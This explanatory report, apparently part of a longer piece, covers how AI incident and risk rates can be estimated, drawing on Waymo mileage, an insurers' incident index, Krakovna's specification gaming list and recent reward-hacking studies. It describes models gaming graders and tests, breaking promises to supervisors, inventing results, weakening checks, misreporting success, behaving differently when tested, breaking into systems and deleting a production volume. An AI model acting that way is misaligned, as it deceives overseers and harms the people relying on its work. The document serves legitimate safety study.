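With mileage data, Abraham and colleagues could also look at the trend in risk. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the monthly number of reported incidents stayed about level, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. They conclude that more driving, rather than more dangerous driving, explains the number of incidents. But the evidence for a fall is weak, because a slope at least this steep would turn up by chance about 27% of the time if there were no real trend.

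Exposure has grown sharply since then. Waymo figures cited by Mengesha and colleagues put its fully autonomous driving at 100 million miles by July 2025 and over 200 million by February 2026. Its cars drove as far in those seven months or so as in all the previous years combined. At a constant crash rate, they would also have had as many crashes, and a chart of crash counts alone would make the cars seem to have become much more dangerous.

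Abraham and colleagues think that experts can learn something from news reports where no official figures exist. They could tell from the AIID's entries when Waymo began driving in California, and when its rival Cruise expanded there and later withdrew. These are changes in exposure. To draw conclusions about risk, the researchers assume that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so the method could miss a faulty software update, which a safety monitor should catch.

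Misuse is even harder to turn into a rate, because attackers don't report their failed attempts. Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to cyberattacks and deepfake scams and found both unclassifiable. Accidents are more promising because a company that runs a coding agent can count the agent's sessions, much as Waymo counts miles, although outsiders seldom see the figures.

### The insurers' index

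*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026) tries to calculate an overall incident rate for the most advanced AI systems, equivalent to road deaths per mile. Its incident index combines generative-AI incidents from the AIID, lawsuits, and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic on matters such as banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. Its usage index combines the numbers of users and messages, the volume of text that models process, and business spending.

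From 2023 to 2025 the incident index rose to 3.8 times its starting level and the usage index to 19.3 times. Incidents per unit of usage therefore fell by about 80%. This ratio also fell in 44 of 45 recalculations that each left out one or two of the data series.

That is a good test of whether one odd series accounts for the result, but it can't detect a problem that several series share. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting in the AIID has grown as AI failures have become routine and less newsworthy. They also note that companies have reason to hide failures in their business systems, and that the true number of these is unknown. If the public hears about a shrinking fraction of failures, the ratio will fall even if AI systems are no more reliable. The researchers themselves call the incident index a "very noisy signal". It mixes actual harms with harms that companies prevented,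 and it covers only three years.

The apparent improvement also depends heavily on the choice of usage measure. When Trout and colleagues divided AIID incidents by business spending on AI models, the ratio fell by 91% in two years, largely because spending had grown 25-fold. When they divided OpenAI's content-moderation figures by the number of messages its users sent, the ratio fell by only 12.5% between 2024 and 2025. The second comparison covers a shorter period, and better detection may have inflated the moderation figures, but both of its numbers come from the same company.

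Several of the paper's authors have a commercial interest in the subject. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which produced the index, and other co-authors work for insurers, insurance brokers, OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper argues that insurers could offer billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030, and a falling incident rate makes that market look more viable. The paper also presents evidence on the other side, including signs that the worst incidents are becoming more severe, from a chatbot inventing a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. An index that counts incidents without weighting them by severity can't show that change.

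Trout and colleagues want insurers to test each system directly before covering it, much as companies hire hackers to probe their own networks. They don't recommend that insurers set prices mainly from past incidents. By their figures, the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so loss records describe systems that customers have already replaced.

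## Krakovna's specification gaming list: what past failures say about future systems

Trout and colleagues worry that loss records describe systems already out of use. That worry applies even more to Victoria Krakovna's list, whose oldest examples date from 1983. The list is still relevant to current AI if old and new systems fail for the same reason.

### How examples get onto the list

Krakovna published the list in April 2018. Several people, including Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson and Alex Irpan, already had collections of AI systems behaving in unintended ways, and Krakovna merged these into one spreadsheet of 30 examples. Anyone can suggest another through an online form. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) put the total at around 60. A later public copy has 69, the newest from 2023, though the original spreadsheet may have grown since. The copy is confusingly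 titled *Goal Misgeneralisation*, a term that usually means a related problem in which a system learns the wrong goal even though its designers specified the right one.

Krakovna checks each suggestion and accepts only behaviour that clearly exploits the stated objective, not solutions that are merely poor or surprising. For instance, a simulated creature that evolves into a tall tower and gains speed by toppling over qualifies, but one that walks slowly doesn't. She is less strict about evidence. Most entries cite research papers, but one relies on a comment on the forum Hacker News.

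Going by the labels in the copy, 26 of the 69 examples involve evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidate solutions, keep the highest scoring and vary them again. Another 29 involve reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward. Seven involve language models, and the remaining seven use other methods.

Only four of the 69 entries come from products that the public used. The other 65 come from simulations, games or experiments. None of the four is a clear case of specification gaming. Two are about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened one user and insisted to another that a date in December 2022 was still in the future. The entries attribute this to the objective of predicting the next word, but outsiders don't know exactly how Microsoft trained the chatbot. The third is about Galactica, a Meta language model that invented scientific papers,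 which language models often do even when nobody has rewarded it. In the fourth, computer-controlled ships in the video game Elite Dangerous acquired extremely powerful weapons, apparently because of a networking fault. The list is therefore very weak evidence about harm from deployed products.

### The boat, the block and the hand

The best-known example is an agent that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game, where the intended goal was to finish the race as quickly as possible. Because a reward that comes only at the finish line is hard to learn from, the agent also earned points for hitting green blocks along the track, a technique called reward shaping. It learned to go round in circles hitting the same blocks and never finished the course.

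In another experiment, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, which is high off the table when the block sits on the blue one. The arm turned the red block upside down instead. Krakovna and colleagues say a better objective would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the red block to line up with the blue one. They add that it is easy to leave out one of these conditions.

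One way to avoid writing such conditions is to let people judge the results. Researchers used human judgements of success to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. This in effect rewarded the hand for appearing to succeed, and it learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the person watching.

### Possibility and frequency

A single well-documented example is enough to show that a kind of failure is possible. The list also shows that specification gaming has recurred for forty years in systems built with very different methods, so it can't be a quirk of one technique.

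The list can't show how often specification gaming occurs. Researchers submit only the failures, and nobody counts the training runs in which the system did what its designers wanted. The 69 examples are consistent with gaming in one run in ten or one in 100,000. Krakovna has also said that part of the list's appeal is that it is fun to read, which probably favours entertaining examples, such as somersaulting robots, over duller ones, such as a model that gets slightly better ratings by padding its answers.

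Designers can easily fix many of these loopholes once they notice them, but the same mistakes come back. In 1998 researchers rewarded a simulated bicycle for moving towards a goal without penalising it for moving away, and it rode in circles. A remedy appeared the following year: if the system loses as many points for moving away as it gains for moving closer, a full circle earns nothing. Yet 17 years later, the boat was circling for points. Krakovna similarly argues that any one loophole looks obvious in hindsight, but fifty of them suggest that designers will keep missing some.

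Another objection is that many entries exploit bugs in physics simulators, which the real world doesn't have. Krakovna and colleagues reply that the underlying problem is a false assumption by the designer, and that designers also make false assumptions outside simulators. They give the example of an imaginary traffic management system whose designers assume that the routing software has no security holes for the system to exploit.

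### From evolved programs to language models

One entry from 2013 describes GenProg, an evolutionary algorithm for repairing faulty software. Its designers scored each repair by comparing the program's output with a file of correct answers. GenProg found a "repair" that deleted the file and made the program output nothing, so there was no difference to measure.

Coding agents now do similar things. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviews recent cases of *reward hacking*, another name for specification gaming, in which agents write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers, or tamper with the tests themselves. Training still reinforces whatever scores well, including behaviour the designer didn't want. But GenProg found its trick through random variation, while a language model can read the scoring code and work out how to satisfy it.

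Researchers can now measure how often specification gaming happens by giving many models the same opportunity to cheat. *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025) describes an experiment in which models were told to beat a strong chess program. The reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, often hacked the test without prompting. The ordinary language models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after being told that normal play wouldn't work.

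Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight such tests, five of which don't involve coding. In one, a model has to complete a set of tasks stored in separate files, one of which is empty. The scoring program, which the model can read, checks only that an answer is in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the scoring program and invented a summary of an article that didn't exist.

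Every leading model they tested gamed the objective at least some of the time in most of the eight settings. To see whether training was responsible, they compared four models with versions that developers had trained further, using reinforcement learning for reasoning. The further-trained version cheated more in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. Some of the increase may reflect ability more than a tendency to cheat, because the original models sometimes couldn't get far enough into a task to cheat.

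### An experiment on what models aim for

A model that does well in training may be trying to do what its developers want, or it may be trying to get a high score from the *grader*, the automated process that evaluates its answers. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to tell them apart.

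Researchers took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy of each version learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. They then gave the copies coding tasks that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

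| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that followed OpenAI's leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. Both versions followed the grader, the late one far more strongly. The late version was already breaking the promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so the documents didn't teach it to be dishonest. It mostly stopped breaking the promise when it came to believe that honesty would score better.

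This is better evidence about future systems than anything on Krakovna's list, because it shows the tendency growing as training continued. But it comes from one training run of a model that is old by late-2026 standards, and the versions tested had none of the safety training that a released model gets. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless coding habits, such as whether the model uses single or double quotation marks. Across 14 evaluations, the late version again sided with the grader more on average, but the strength of the trend varied a lot from one evaluation to another.

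It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more often. Rogero, who writes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of catastrophic risks from AI, cites studies that point in both directions. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), a benchmark of 21 text-based games with planted loopholes, found that a model's rate of cheating in one setting didn't predict its rate in another. It is therefore much harder to forecast how much a future model will cheat than to forecast that it will sometimes cheat.

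Laboratory cases have mostly done little harm. That is a fair criticism of Krakovna's list but a weaker one of more recent evidence. Rogero reports that Transluce, a non-profit research lab, searched transcripts of real coding sessions for agents that misreported their success or weakened the checks on their work, and found severe cases in nearly 2% of the transcripts. According to Rogero, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were apparently trying to cheat on their tests. They found security holes that the designers hadn't allowed for, much like the imaginary traffic system of 2020.

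### A clean record and the rule of three

The worst accidents may be so rare that no database contains one yet. A simple calculation shows the most that a record without such accidents can rule out.

Suppose that each use of a system has the same probability *p* of causing a disaster, and that the uses are independent of one another. The chance of getting through *n* uses without a disaster is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

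(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By what statisticians call the rule of three, the probability of disaster could still be as high as 0.3% per use after 1,000 clean trials. At that rate, a product used a million times a day would cause 3,000 disasters a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million clean trials.

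Even this is optimistic for AI, because it assumes the trials are comparable. When a developer releases a new model, the old model's record is still some evidence about the new one, but there is no formula for how much. Similarly, a million polite conversations are little evidence of what a model will do with access to a company's servers. The trials may not be independent either, since thousands of agents running on the same model can all fail in response to the same trigger.

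Systems can also behave differently in tests than in use. In a 2001 experiment included in Krakovna's list, a researcher measured how fast digital organisms multiplied in a test environment and deleted the mutants that multiplied faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to "play dead" in the test and multiply quickly outside it. Højmark and colleagues found that some current models, including GPT-5.5, recognised a question about graders and users as a test and chose the answer they expected to look good. Even a thousand trials without a failure may be weak evidence of how such a model behaves in use.

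### Do minor accidents predict major ones?

If disasters are too rare to count, one alternative is to count small accidents. In 1931 the American safety engineer Herbert Heinrich proposed that for every accident with a major injury there are 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. If that proportion were fixed, a factory could estimate its risk of a serious accident from its minor injuries and near misses, and reduce that risk by preventing them.

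Later researchers couldn't check the figures, because Heinrich's original records were no longer available. A bigger problem is that minor and major accidents often have different causes. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel concluded that BP had wrongly taken improving injury rates as a sign that its refineries were adequately protected against fires and explosions. A drop in slips and falls doesn't show that a refinery's pressure-relief equipment works.

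Minor AI accidents are a useful warning of major ones when both have the same cause. An agent that deletes a family's photos and one that deletes a company's database may both have had more access than they needed, so the first is good evidence that the second can happen. Invented legal citations are much weaker evidence about whether an agent will break out of a sandbox. Even when the cause is the same, there is no reason to expect a fixed ratio of minor to major accidents, because the damage depends on what people have connected the agent to. As companies give agents access to more important systems, the same mistake will do more harm.

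### What incident records add to testing

Incident records can also reveal kinds of failure that the usual tests aren't designed to find. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, the October 2026 study of 1,331 incidents involving children, assigned each incident one main cause:

| Main cause | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people deployed, designed or governed the product | 779 | 59% |
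| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Failure of the model itself | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

Most safety tests assess a model's answers one at a time, and would probably miss much of the largest group. In one case, a 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversations with a companion chatbot. Such harm can build up without any single message breaking a safety rule, so a test has to cover the whole relationship to find it. In another case, a weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore flagged a student's bag of chips as a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. An accuracy test would have recorded one false alarm, but the error became serious because nobody had to check the image before the police responded.

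The percentages are less reliable than the examples. The researchers didn't test the products on any benchmarks, so they identified likely blind spots without measuring them. Agreement between the two people who classified the causes was only moderate, and the researchers call those findings provisional. Of the 1,331 incidents, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, which depends on what journalists cover.

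News reports are also a poor way to find out why an AI agent failed. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) apply aviation's idea that an accident has a chain of causes. They look for system factors, such as flawed training or developer instructions; contextual factors, such as an ambiguous request or a tool with too much access; and cognitive errors, in which the agent overlooks or misunderstands something or makes a bad decision.

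The press found a clear contextual factor in the PocketOS deletion, an access token with very broad permissions. The agent presumably made a cognitive error too, but the public account doesn't show which one. It may have mistaken the production volume for a test copy, or known what it was deleting and gone ahead anyway. The first error would call for clearer labels, and the second for changes to the model's training.

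To tell them apart, an investigator would need the agent's activity log, including its prompts, written reasoning and commands. Ezell and colleagues want developers and the companies that use agents to keep these logs and give them to investigators on request, along with documentation of the system and its tools. Public databases rarely have this material because reporting is voluntary and logs can contain private information. Written reasoning doesn't fully explain an agent's behaviour, since a model can act on beliefs about its grader without writing them down. Højmark and colleagues addressed this by changing what the model believed and observing whether its behaviour changed. An investigator with access to the model as well as the log could similarly rerun the task with the production volume clearly labelled and see whether the agent still deletes it.
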